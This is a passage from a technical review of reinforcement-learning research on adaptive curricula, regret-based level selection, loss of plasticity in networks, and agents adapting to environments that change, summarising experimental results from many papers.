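In their 2021 work on robust PLR, Jiang and colleagues trained students on small mazes for 250 million steps and tested them on unfamiliar ones, many designed by people. With the same number of weight updates, robust PLR solved significantly more test mazes than either domain randomisation or the original PLR. They also trained students to drive on random tracks and tested them on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits. Robust PLR again did best. Domain randomisation did moderately well, beating both PAIRED and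 a version of PAIRED with level replay, because random tracks sometimes include hairpin bends like those on real circuits.

A year later, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reported larger gains for ACCEL. Students trained with ACCEL solved nearly all of a set of test mazes, compared with less than 80% for PLR. On mazes 51 cells wide, far larger than any in training, ACCEL succeeded 53% of the time and PLR 25%, while the other methods failed. On obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible score, almost three times PLR's result. The paper suggests that most random courses were useless for learning. The walker loses 100 points if it falls, so a student that meets only very hard courses may learn to stay upright without moving forward.

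However, ACCEL also had the advantage of beginning with simple levels, while its competitors drew from the full range of difficulty from the start. When the researchers added ACCEL's two features to PLR one at a time, editing levels improved the results, but starting with simple levels mattered more on the walker. The same difference remains in the 2026 walker experiments of *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, where domain randomisation and PLR draw each course independently and ACCEL evolves its courses from a preset starting point. Such comparisons cannot separate the benefit of choosing levels well from the benefit of starting with easy ones.

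### Regret estimates that favour mastered levels

Rutherford and colleagues questioned the gains for a different reason. They found that the usual regret estimates follow the student's success rate more closely than its regret, so they often favour levels the student has already mastered. The researchers checked which levels the teachers kept in store, averaged over training:

| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
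|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR | 84–85% | 0.01–0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL | 94–97% | 0.01 |
| Random candidates for SFL | 69% | 0.01 |
| Chosen by SFL | 59% | 0.22 |

Learnability can be at most 0.25. The average learnability of ACCEL's stored levels was about the same as that of SFL's unselected random candidates, and the average for PLR's stored levels was at most slightly higher, although each method had its own student.

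The test results were consistent with this. On a simulated navigation task with one robot, all the methods had similar average success over 10,000 solvable levels, but SFL did best on the levels that each student found hardest. With four robots sharing the space, SFL beat domain randomisation, but PLR and ACCEL did not. Domain randomisation also did about as well as the other methods on grid mazes when the researchers halved the number of walls.

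The replay mechanism itself seems sound, since PLR and ACCEL improved on the navigation task when they ranked levels by learnability. A much cruder rule, which gives equal weight to every level that the student sometimes solves and sometimes fails, also beat PLR and ACCEL, though it did worse than SFL. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discarding levels that the student always solves or never solves.

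Better level selection need not make training much slower. On the one-robot task, training took 42 minutes with domain randomisation and 46 with SFL. Robust PLR took 84 minutes and the equivalent version of ACCEL took 98, because both play many levels without training on them.

### Regret that no training can remove

Even a perfect measure of regret can mislead a teacher when the student can only guess, as with the two identical doors. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call the regret that the student cannot eliminate "irreducible regret". Their example is a pair of T-shaped mazes that look the same but have the goal on opposite sides. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way, so guessing leaves an average regret of 1.

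Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where regret is never more than 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret will end up choosing each T-maze half the time and never choosing ordinary mazes, even if the student still fails there. The student then has the smallest possible worst-case regret, as the guarantee behind PAIRED and robust PLR requires, but it may be unable to solve an ordinary maze. When the researchers gave robust PLR exact regret values, it trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary mazes.

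They found the same failure in a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The teacher decides whether the student can see which lever is correct. When the answer is hidden, all rewards and penalties are ten times larger. A student that guesses blindly then averages about −9.7, so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret cannot exceed 2. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and its students failed even when they could see the correct lever.

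Beukman and colleagues propose a repair called ReMiDi, which trains in rounds:

1. Train the student with a regret-maximising teacher for a fixed number of steps.
2. Set aside the levels that this teacher chose, and preserve the student's behaviour in the situations that arise on them.
3. Start a new teacher that can choose only levels the student can tell apart from the earlier ones. Update the student only in situations that the earlier levels could not have produced.
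4. Repeat for a few rounds.

If each round reaches equilibrium, the student's regret on the earlier levels stays the same and its worst-case regret on the remaining levels does not rise. In the lever game, ReMiDi's students always pulled the correct lever when they could see it. In a test with four simulated robots, the teacher could choose between walking tasks and a task that required guessing a hidden action. ReMiDi's half-cheetah averaged a return of 321 for walking, compared with −19 for robust PLR, and ReMiDi also did better with the other three robots.

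The researchers designed these experiments to produce irreducible regret, and they say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that crude regret estimates do not reliably identify the troublesome levels, so more accurate estimates could make the problem worse. ReMiDi also requires a way to determine whether a sequence of observations and actions could have occurred on the earlier levels. The researchers could calculate this in their environments, but it may be impractical elsewhere.

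Scoring levels by learnability avoids only some of these traps. A blind guess among 64 levers rarely succeeds, so those levels have a learnability of about 0.015 and SFL would skip them. But a blind guess in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so they would still get the highest possible score.

### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Most of these comparisons used mazes, racetracks or the two-legged walker. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots. They ran each curriculum on each robot with five random seeds, for a total of 350 training runs. Every curriculum trained the same kind of student with PPO and had the same number of simulation steps for a given robot.

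Eight numbers describe a terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. Scaling a random terrain towards flat ground makes it easier. At a quarter of full difficulty, for example, a 20-degree slope becomes a 5-degree one. Three of the curricula use domain randomisation, each with a different fixed distribution. The first draws from the full range of terrains, the second uses only terrains at a tenth of full difficulty, and the third picks a random difficulty for each terrain. The last two are controls, because they provide easier terrain without adapting to the student.

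The study also included a version of the hand-designed terrain ladder from Rudin and colleagues. Each group of 32 robots keeps one random terrain throughout training. The terrain becomes harder if at least half the group succeeds, and easier if the robots cover less than half the commanded distance.

The tests used random terrains at quarter, half and full difficulty, and a held-out set of structured terrains such as regular stairs, trenches and waves. An episode counted as a success if the robot travelled far enough without falling. The table gives the Go1 robot's success rates in per cent.

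| Curriculum | Random, quarter difficulty | Random, full difficulty | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation, full range | 34.9 | 3.9 | 30.2 |
| Randomisation, easy only | 61.6 | 13.2 | 38.6 |
| Randomisation, mixed difficulty | 61.2 | 15.8 | 42.5 |
| Terrain ladder | 62.3 | 19.1 | 45.8 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 | 8.3 | 38.3 |
| PLR with learnability scores | 45.1 | 10.3 | 40.5 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 16.0 | 45.1 |
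| PAIRED | 28.9 | 4.1 | 37.3 |

For each robot and type of test, Gilewicz and colleagues formed a top group from the best method and every method not significantly worse. No method was in all 20 top groups. The ladder was in 13, ACCEL was in 11, and full-range randomisation and robust PLR were in none.

The best method also differed between robots. On held-out terrain, the ladder did best on Go1, ACCEL on Go2, and PLR with learnability scores on Barkour. A variant of PAIRED in which the two students imitate each other did best on every Spot test, but on Go2 it solved only 0.2% of the quarter-difficulty terrains. On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, different methods did best on quarter-difficulty and held-out terrain.

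### What the easy controls show

On Go1's quarter-difficulty terrain, the ladder beat full-range randomisation by 27.4 points, and training only on easy terrain, with no adaptation, beat it by 26.7. The easy-terrain students trained on no slope steeper than about two degrees, yet they also did better than the full-range students at full difficulty, the distribution the full-range students had trained on. The full-range students probably fell too often to learn to walk well.

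Some commands make the Go1 robot turn and finish close to where it started, so even a robot that followed every command perfectly would succeed only about 70% of the time. This limit exaggerates the tie on Go1. But the scores were also nearly equal on Barkour, where the limit is about 95%, with 59.5% for easy terrain alone and 60.1% for the ladder.

On held-out terrain, the ladder beat the easy-only students by 7.2 points on Go1 and 14.5 on Barkour. Easy terrain seems to be enough for learning to walk over mild bumps, but not to handle tall stairs or wide trenches.

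Full-range randomisation also did poorly partly because four of the robots were given a range designed for a fifth. Gilewicz and colleagues set the range so that random terrains would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible for W01-TEK. That robot solved 84.5% of the quarter-difficulty terrains when trained with full-range randomisation, compared with 91.2% when trained with the best method. The same range was much too hard for the other four robots. At full difficulty, the best method solved 19% of terrains on Go1, and no method solved more than 5% on Go2, Barkour or Spot.

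The count of top groups is only a rough guide. Each group required 13 comparisons with the best method, or 260 in all, with no correction for multiple tests, so chance may explain some of the exclusions. A method with erratic results can also qualify more easily than a reliable one. On W01-TEK, a PAIRED variant that averaged 70.3% was in a top group because its results varied so much between runs, while easy-only training, which averaged a steady 90.2%, was left out.

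All the runs used one learning algorithm, so a different learner might change the ranking. Scores on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training ended. The study's version of SFL was PLR with a different way of scoring levels, and it left out SFL's regular search through a large new pool of levels. The policies were blind to the terrain and had no recurrent memory, so the study measures how robustly a robot walks more than how well it adapts to what it discovers.

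### What adaptation adds

The fairest comparisons are between methods that draw new levels from the same source, as robust PLR and full-range randomisation do. They differ in whether a teacher selects among the levels. Selection added 11.0 points on Go1's quarter-difficulty terrain and 12.6 on Barkour's, but made no significant difference on the other three robots. Robust PLR made these gains even though it used part of its budget to score terrains without training on them. These results support the claim that selection can beat random variation, at least where much of the random variation is too hard.

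ACCEL and easy-only randomisation both draw new terrains from the easy range, but ACCEL also selects and edits them. ACCEL did better than easy-only randomisation on held-out terrain on all five robots, by 2.1 to 10.0 points, but worse on quarter-difficulty terrain on Go1, Go2 and Barkour. So easy levels alone probably don't account for ACCEL's early gains on the walker, although they are a simpler explanation for a good part of them.

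Mixed difficulty is a stronger baseline. On held-out terrain, ACCEL scored 2.6 to 6.0 points higher than it on four robots and one point lower on W01-TEK. The ladder scored 8.6 points higher than mixed difficulty on Barkour and 3.3 higher on Go1, but less than half a point higher on the other three. Adapting the curriculum can still help once the range of difficulty is sensible, but the gain is smaller and varies with the robot.

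The evidence does not support a general ranking of the adaptive methods, or the assumption that a high regret estimate marks a level at the edge of the student's ability. The ladder did well without a regret estimate, but it depends on a designer knowing how to make a terrain harder. Mixed-difficulty randomisation requires the same knowledge and takes no more compute than ordinary domain randomisation, so it is a better baseline for new curricula than randomising over the full range.

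## Can a changing environment damage the agent's ability to learn?

A curriculum helps only if the agent can still learn from the levels it receives. Training adjusts the network's existing weights, so the weights learned from earlier data are the starting point for learning from later data. If the data keep shifting, that starting point can get worse, and the network may then generalise poorly or struggle to learn anything new.

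An agent's ability to learn can suffer in a fixed environment too, because the agent meets different states as its policy improves. An adaptive curriculum also changes the levels, and it creates a feedback loop because the agent's results determine which levels it trains on next.

### Early data can have a lasting effect

The effect of shifting data is hard to isolate in reinforcement learning because the policy determines which data the network sees. In *The Impact of Non-stationarity on Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) therefore began with a task of labelling small photographs in ten classes. They disturbed the data for the first 1,000 passes, then trained for another 1,500 passes on the full, correct dataset.

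Each disturbance imitated something that happens in reinforcement learning. In one version, the dataset started small and grew, as it does for an agent that gradually reaches more of its environment. In another, the labels started wrong and the researchers corrected them bit by bit, as when an agent's value estimates are biased at first. In a third, the wrong labels changed at random on every pass.

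| Early training data | Final training error (%) | Final test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.17 | 14.8 |
| Random labels, redrawn every pass | 0.19 | 16.8 |
| Wrong labels, gradually corrected | 0.20 | 19.2 |
| Small dataset, gradually enlarged | 0.18 | 23.4 |

All four networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so training error did not reveal the problem. The small dataset did the most harm, probably because it provided the least variety early in training.

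A follow-up experiment suggests how the harm arises. Igl and colleagues trained networks on data with a fixed amount of disturbance, measured how useful the resulting features were for the real task, and then trained the networks on correct data. Features that supported about 60% accuracy led to clearly worse final results, while those that supported only about 30% did little lasting harm. The researchers propose that a network discards useless features but keeps mediocre ones, which they call "legacy features", and memorises the examples that those features don't fit.

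A damaged network still gives the right answers on its training data, so a new network can learn from those answers. When Igl and colleagues trained a fresh network only to copy a damaged network's labels for the training images, it recovered the test accuracy of a network that had never seen disturbed data. Their method for reinforcement learning, Iterated Relearning (ITER), does the same with policies:

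1. Train a policy network and its value function as usual, here with PPO.
2. Create a second network with random weights. While the first continues to train, teach the second to match its action probabilities and value predictions on the same data.
3. Gradually reduce the weight on imitation, so that the second network also learns from the rewards.
4. Discard the first network, continue with the second, and repeat.

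The second network is also trained on some shifting data, but far less than a policy trained from scratch, because it starts by copying a policy that is already competent. ITER requires extra computation but no extra interaction with the environment.

Igl and colleagues tested ITER on five Procgen games with 500 training levels each. ITER raised the average score on new levels for both PPO and a method with stronger regularisation. In Climber, it improved scores only on new levels, as expected from the labelling experiment, while in BigFish it improved scores on training levels too. The evidence is limited to two runs per game, and the researchers left out games where PPO had a small generalisation gap or barely generalised.

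### Loss of plasticity

The networks in the labelling experiment could still fit new data. A more serious problem is loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to learn from new data as training goes on. This differs from forgetting, where the network gets worse at what it learned earlier.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each of which was to distinguish two classes of photographs, such as cats and houses. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a network that kept its ability to learn would have kept its accuracy. The networks labelled up to 88% of test images correctly in early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

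The same researchers used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The robot did well until the first change, then worse and worse. But when they kept the friction constant, performance also collapsed after about three million steps, and by 20 million the robot was failing in every episode. This kind of failure therefore doesn't require a changing environment. Experiments with these robots typically stop at around three million steps, which is too early to show the collapse. It was partly caused by the default settings of Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights, which sometimes allowed very large updates. Better settings reduced the decline under changing friction but did not prevent it.

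Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity:

- Many units (artificial neurons) had become dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, training no longer changes the unit's incoming weights.
- The weights had grown. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by a tenth, but a weight of 10 by only a thousandth.
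- The features had become less diverse, with many units carrying nearly the same information. The usual measure is effective rank, roughly the number of independent features in a layer.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives new random incoming weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the network's behaviour doesn't suddenly change, and protects the units from replacement until they have had time to become useful. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it largely preserved the walking robot's ability to adapt to new friction. A penalty on its own also worked, but it had to be so strong that it kept the robot from finding better ways to walk.

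*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) describes experiments closer to training on generated levels. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100 small mazes, replaced these with 100 new ones from the same generator, and repeated this for several rounds. Agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds than agents that started each round with fresh weights. When the researchers added the new mazes to the old ones instead, earlier training improved performance on the training mazes but hurt it on unseen ones. So even when the generator never changes, training for a long time on one small batch of levels before moving to the next can harm a network's performance.

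Weight size was the best predictor of plasticity loss on the training mazes. Methods that pulled all the weights towards zero or towards their starting values helped in every condition, whereas resetting only the final layer did not.

Training on varied tasks may even protect a network's ability to learn when the tasks arrive together instead of one after another. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) compared agents trained on 10, 25 and 50 simulated robot-arm tasks and found that large networks had far fewer dormant units when they trained on more tasks. The effect of a changing environment also depends on the learning algorithm, and the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it typically does more harm to methods that learn from a large store of past experience than to PPO.

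### Students in an adaptive curriculum

Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined whether student agents remain able to learn under an adaptive curriculum. They trained the students with PPO in Kinetix, where each level is a two-dimensional physics puzzle built from shapes, joints and thrusters. Small levels have up to 7 shapes and 1 joint, Medium levels up to 9 shapes and 2 joints, and Large levels up to 16 shapes and 6 joints. Most runs lasted two billion steps, with five random seeds per setting.

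They first compared PLR, which replays levels with high estimated regret, with domain randomisation. Agents trained with PLR earned higher returns, but their features were more alike and their value functions ranked outcomes less accurately. The researchers measured ranking by checking whether states with higher predicted returns led to higher actual returns. Accurate ranking matters because PPO uses the predictions to estimate which actions turned out better than expected, and PLR uses them to score levels.

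Under PLR, students did worse on more complex levels and showed stronger signs of damage. Weights grew in all three settings, but most in Large, where the value function's ranking also deteriorated most and the effective rank of the features fell most sharply. The gradients (the raw updates computed during training), however, were largest in Small, where students did best.

PLR's choice of levels also fitted the student less well in complex settings. In Large, the replayed levels had high positive value loss, a common estimate of regret, but low learnability, because the student rarely solved them. This resembles regret stagnation, in which a teacher keeps choosing levels where the student has nothing left to learn. Obando-Ceron and colleagues suggest that the levels may instead have been useful, but the student had become less able to learn from them. They did not test whether the remaining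 regret could be reduced. The paper is also inconsistent about whether PLR ranked levels by positive value loss, as stated in the text, or by MaxMC, as stated in the list of settings. If the list is right, high positive value loss is only indirect evidence that PLR gave a level high priority.

The researchers then tried to repair the student while leaving the curriculum rule unchanged. They concentrated on two of the fixes they tested:

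- Weight clipping limits the size of the value function's weights. After each update, it cuts any weight outside a fixed range back to the nearest limit.
- Categorical value prediction, in a form called HL-Gauss, changes how the value function learns. Instead of predicting one number, the network spreads probability over 51 ranges of possible values, and its estimate is the average. With the usual squared error, a prediction that is off by 10 pushes on the network's output 100 times as hard as one that is off by 0.1. With HL-Gauss, this push has a fixed limit.

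Weight clipping and categorical prediction both helped in the Small and Medium settings. In Large, clipping greatly increased the return, while categorical prediction helped only modestly and added little when combined with clipping. Together, they limited weight growth and kept the value function's ranking much more accurate in all three settings. They also improved transfer to hand-designed levels that the students had never seen.

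In training on Small levels for five billion steps, the ordinary student's return declined after the first two billion, while the repaired student's kept rising. A comparison of curricula can therefore depend on when the experimenter stops training. In another test, training moved from Small levels to Medium and back. The ordinary student lost much of what it had gained on Medium levels, while the repaired student kept more of its gains.

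The two fixes also helped students trained with SFL, which selects levels by learnability, and with ACCEL, which edits useful levels. But they helped even under plain domain randomisation, where the distribution of levels never changes. This suggests that much of the problem comes from long training with PPO on difficult, varied levels rather than from the adaptive curriculum.

The experiments show that changing the student can improve results under an unchanged curriculum rule, but not that adaptive replay causes the damage or that any one of the measured changes causes poor performance. Weight clipping could help for reasons other than preventing weight growth. Less diverse features can't fully explain the poor performance, because the repaired students in Small and Medium ended with a lower effective rank than the ordinary ones but earned more. All the evidence comes from one simulator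 and one learning algorithm.

### A million simulations at once

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for why students in Kinetix stop improving. In each round of PPO, the current policy plays in many copies of the simulator at once, and PPO then updates the policy repeatedly on that batch of experience. Each batch is only a sample, so the direction of improvement estimated from it is partly wrong. If the policy changes too much in each round, these errors keep pushing it back and forth around a good solution, and performance levels off.

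On this account, the network may still be fully able to learn. To check this, the researchers trained a policy to control 512 different simulated robot bodies. When its performance levelled off, they constrained it to stay closer to its earlier versions, so that it changed less in each round. It immediately began to improve again, and eventually did as well as policies trained that way from the start. When they relaxed the constraint, performance fell again. A network that had lost its plasticity would be unlikely to recover so easily.

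A larger batch helps because it gives a more accurate update direction and, in PPO, makes the policy change more slowly relative to the amount of experience. Beukman and colleagues applied this to SFL in Kinetix. With the standard 2,048 parallel simulations, students stopped improving before ten billion steps and then got worse. With 1,048,576 simulations on 128 graphics processors, they kept improving up to one trillion steps, in runs with three random seeds. The benefit was greatest on Large levels, while about 65,000 simulations seemed to be enough for Small ones.

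The larger runs also let SFL search more candidate levels, but a wider search with only 8,192 simulations did not prevent the plateau. Keeping the policy closer to its earlier versions delayed the plateau, as did lowering the learning rate, which fits the explanation. More simulations also put a greater variety of levels into each batch, which may account for some of the gain.

The method uses a huge amount of experience. Each simulation runs for 256 steps per round, so a round takes about 524,000 steps with 2,048 simulations and 268 million with a million. With a million simulations, one trillion steps therefore allow about 3,700 rounds, roughly as many as the standard setup completes in two billion steps. Two billion steps would allow a million simulations just seven rounds. This may be why Obando-Ceron and colleagues, who kept the total number of steps fixed, saw little benefit from increasing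 simulations from 2,048 to 4,096. Their fixes worked even with 128 simulations, which makes those fixes more practical when the simulator is slow.

Both explanations can be true at once, since a student's network can deteriorate while its updates are also too large for the data they are based on. Beukman and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from a fixed set of robot bodies, with no teacher choosing levels, and they studied only tasks with frequent rewards. To separate the two causes in Kinetix, an experimenter could take a student that has stopped improving, either make its updates smaller or copy its policy into a fresh network, as ITER does, and see which change restarts learning.

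## What happens when the world changes during an episode?

The changes in the last section all happened during training, but a robot's motor can also fail in the middle of a task after training. Usually nobody tells the agent, so it has to detect the change itself.

### How fast should old evidence fade?

With the noisy buttons, which give a reward with probability 0.8 (good) or 0.2 (bad), one reward from the left leaves the agent with a belief of 0.8 that left is good. Now suppose that the buttons swap with probability 0.1 before each press. Left will be good at the next press if it is good now and the buttons stay put, or if it is bad now and they swap:

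0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The agent therefore needs an extra step before it applies Bayes' rule to the next result. If *P*(*M*′ | *M*) is the probability that task *M* turns into task *M*′, the belief before the next result is

*b̃*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*M*′) = Σ<sub>*M*</sub> *P*(*M*′ | *M*) *b*<sub>*t*</sub>(*M*)

Each possible swap moves the belief a fifth of the way back towards 0.5. If the agent saw no further results, its belief of 0.8 would fall to about 0.53 after ten presses. Even an endless run of rewards from the left button cannot raise the belief above about 0.87 before the next press.

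This discounting makes the agent switch buttons much sooner after a swap. Suppose the left button gives ten rewards in a row and the buttons then swap once. An agent that treats the buttons as fixed needs one failure to cancel each earlier reward, so it presses left about 18 more times on average before switching. An agent that allows for swaps needs between two and three presses on average. But it does worse if the buttons never swap, because two failures in a row make it leave the good button even after a long run of rewards, and the good button fails twice in a row 4% of the time.

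### Preparing for change in training

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, treated a changing world as a sequence of related tasks. They adapted MAML, which trains starting weights θ for fast gradient updates. In their version, the gradient steps use data from task *i*, but training scores the result on task *i* + 1. With a single step, training minimises

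E [ *L*<sub>*i*+1</sub>( θ − α∇<sub>θ</sub>*L*<sub>*i*</sub>(θ) ) ]

so it favours updates that suit the coming task over the one that has just ended.

They tested this on a simulated six-legged robot, with two legs weakening steadily from full strength to none over seven episodes. Of the 15 possible pairs of legs, they used 12 in training and kept three for testing. The meta-trained agent did worse than the others in the first episode, caught up after one or two episodes, and was well ahead by the sixth and seventh. An agent that kept training with PPO did no better than one that didn't adapt, and sometimes worse.

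The legs weakened only between episodes. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for a change at any moment. Their agent has a network that predicts how the robot will move, and a planner that uses the predictions to choose actions. At every time step, the agent does the following:

1. Start from the weights that training produced.
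2. Update them using only the last *M* time steps.
3. Plan with the updated network, take one action, and repeat.

Training prepares the weights for changes during an episode by scoring the updated network's predictions over the next *K* steps. Evidence older than *M* steps drops out, so it needs no special treatment.

In simulation, the researchers trained a two-legged runner with one random joint disabled throughout each run. They then tested it with a disabled joint that had always worked in training, and in runs where the disabled joint changed partway through. With equal amounts of training data, their method outperformed all the alternatives. One alternative, an ordinary prediction network that also took a gradient step at every time step, did better in unfamiliar conditions than a network that never changed, but worse when the robot had to adapt quickly. Gradient steps alone changed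 the network too slowly when training had not prepared the weights for them.

They also trained a small, real six-legged robot on about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces: carpet, styrofoam and turf. Adapting made little difference on those surfaces. But the adaptive version followed its path much more closely than the others in conditions that had not occurred in training: when the robot lost a leg, climbed a slope, pulled a load or received faulty position estimates.

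Another approach is to include the sudden change in training and keep the weights fixed afterwards. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) cut the power to motors at a random moment in each simulated episode. During training, the value network receives information about which joints have failed and forms an internal summary. The policy receives only recent sensor readings and learns to reproduce that summary from them, so it has to infer the fault. It also sets its own stepping frequency, since a heavy robot cannot make up for a dead motor with rapid steps. The researchers tested the policy on a real 68 kg robot on flat ground and in simulation on uneven terrain.

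### When further training is enough

Continued training did badly in these comparisons partly because it had so little data. Al-Shedivat and colleagues showed this with a wrestling game, in which simulated robots try to push each other out of a ring. The test opponents improved between rounds as if they had practised for another 90 episodes, while the agent got only three episodes per round. In most cases, the meta-trained agents raised their win rate within about 100 episodes, and the other agents' results often got worse.

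When rounds lasted more than 50 episodes, however, agents that kept training with PPO learned to compete with the new opponents. The meta-trained agents did about as well as they had with three episodes, probably because they always took three gradient steps from the same starting weights. In a separate ranking based on 1,000 matches, RL² agents, which adapt through memory alone, did no better than ordinary agents with memory. These results favour meta-trained weight updates, but they don't show that frozen weights are enough.

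Whether further training works also depends on the learning algorithm and the size of the change. In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) studied agents with no special preparation for change. PPO recovered from gradual shifts in the rewards, but DQN, which learns from a large store of past experience, did not. Neither recovered from severe changes. DQN became much more stable when the researchers used advance knowledge of the changes to manage its stored data and exploration. For PPO, they added networks that predict the next observation and reward, and gave the agent a bonus wherever the predictions were wrong. This drew the agent towards the parts of the world that had changed and helped it recover even from severe changes.

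An agent can also use prediction errors to decide when its stored data are out of date. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, did this with DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy inside a learned model of the world. Every 100 frames, a detector calculates *z*<sub>*t*</sub>, which is how far the model's latest error lies above its recent average, in standard deviations. It then updates a running total:

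*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *z*<sub>*t*</sub> − 0.5)

and signals a change when the total exceeds 8. An error that stays three standard deviations too high adds 2.5 each time, so it triggers the alarm at the fourth check. Slow drift in the error moves the recent average along with it and has little effect on the total.

After an alarm, the agent keeps its networks but deletes all but the latest 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 recorded steps. Yang compared this with continuing to train on all the data, and with resetting the part of the model that predicts the dynamics. The table gives average returns for a simulated walker over three random seeds. Each response was triggered at the known moment of change.

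| Change | Frames since change | Keep everything | Reset the dynamics model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding the old data led to the fastest recovery, although the later difference between this and resetting the model is too small to count. When the detector had to find the change in gravity itself, it took 200 to 1,000 frames and raised no false alarms beforehand, and the agent recovered equally well. But when gravity rose by only half, much of the old data was still valid, and the agent that kept all its data returned to about 900, its level before the change, while the one that discarded its old data reached only about 716. All the runs began from the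 same trained agent, and Yang tested only one robot body.

Small corrections, by contrast, can fail when the change is severe. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, a 2026 study of faults in a simulated humanoid, corrections added while the robot was moving improved a frozen policy's performance under mild and moderate faults but worsened it at some of the most severe levels.

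### Changes that follow a pattern

Discounting treats every change as random, which wastes information if changes are predictable. If the buttons swapped before every press, a belief of 0.8 in the left button should become 0.2, but discounting would move it towards 0.5.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) introduced LILAC, an agent that learns patterns in how conditions change between episodes. After each episode, one network summarises the hidden conditions as a vector *z*. A second network, with memory, predicts the next episode's *z* from the earlier ones, and the policy acts on this prediction. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach an invisible target that moved a fixed distance around a circle between episodes. Standard algorithms settled on an average behaviour, while LILAC predicted the next position and earned higher,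 steadier returns. It also did better when wind or loads changed.

LILAC performed about equally well whether the target moved 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 radians at a time, but better when the target stood still. Its main limitation is that it uses one prediction for the whole episode, so it can't correct a wrong guess or respond to a change partway through. Researchers are still developing methods that model how the hidden conditions evolve, as *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* notes.

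### Changes that leave no trace

All these methods need some sign that the world has changed. With the two buttons, a failure of the left button is also evidence in favour of the right one. But if each button could change independently, an agent that always pressed left would never discover that the right one had improved.

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies the same problem in machines. A motor that the current task doesn't use can weaken without affecting anything the agent observes, and the next task may depend on it. A detector that only watches the data can't find such a fault. The method therefore uses a limited budget of test movements, first to locate the weak motor and then to estimate its remaining strength. For each possible future task, it either provides a corrected policy with a lower bound on its expected return or switches to a safe fallback. The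 bound is only as reliable as the method's model of possible faults, which allows for at most one fault.

### Opponents that keep learning

Other learning agents are a source of change that no designer has to program. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. The hiders had the first 40% of each episode to prepare. Neither team got any reward for using objects, but each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve:

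| Episodes so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps far from the shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
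| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Random variation in the surroundings mattered too, since fewer of these phases appeared when the researchers reduced it.

To see whether the skills carried over, Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with ones that started from scratch and ones first trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: returning to a starting point after locking a box, finding the right order in which to lock four boxes, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of hidden objects. They also learned to build a shelter a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, although hiders had built shelters for most of their training.

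Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately, and that the gains came from a better representation of objects and places. The tests also measure the agents' head start in further training, not their ability to adapt within an episode. The wrestling experiments are better evidence of such adaptation because the opponent improved while the agent was being tested.

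### How unfamiliar are the changes in tests?

Most of these experiments include something new at test time, but it is often a new instance of a familiar change.

| Experiment | Changes in training | New in the test |
|---|---|---|
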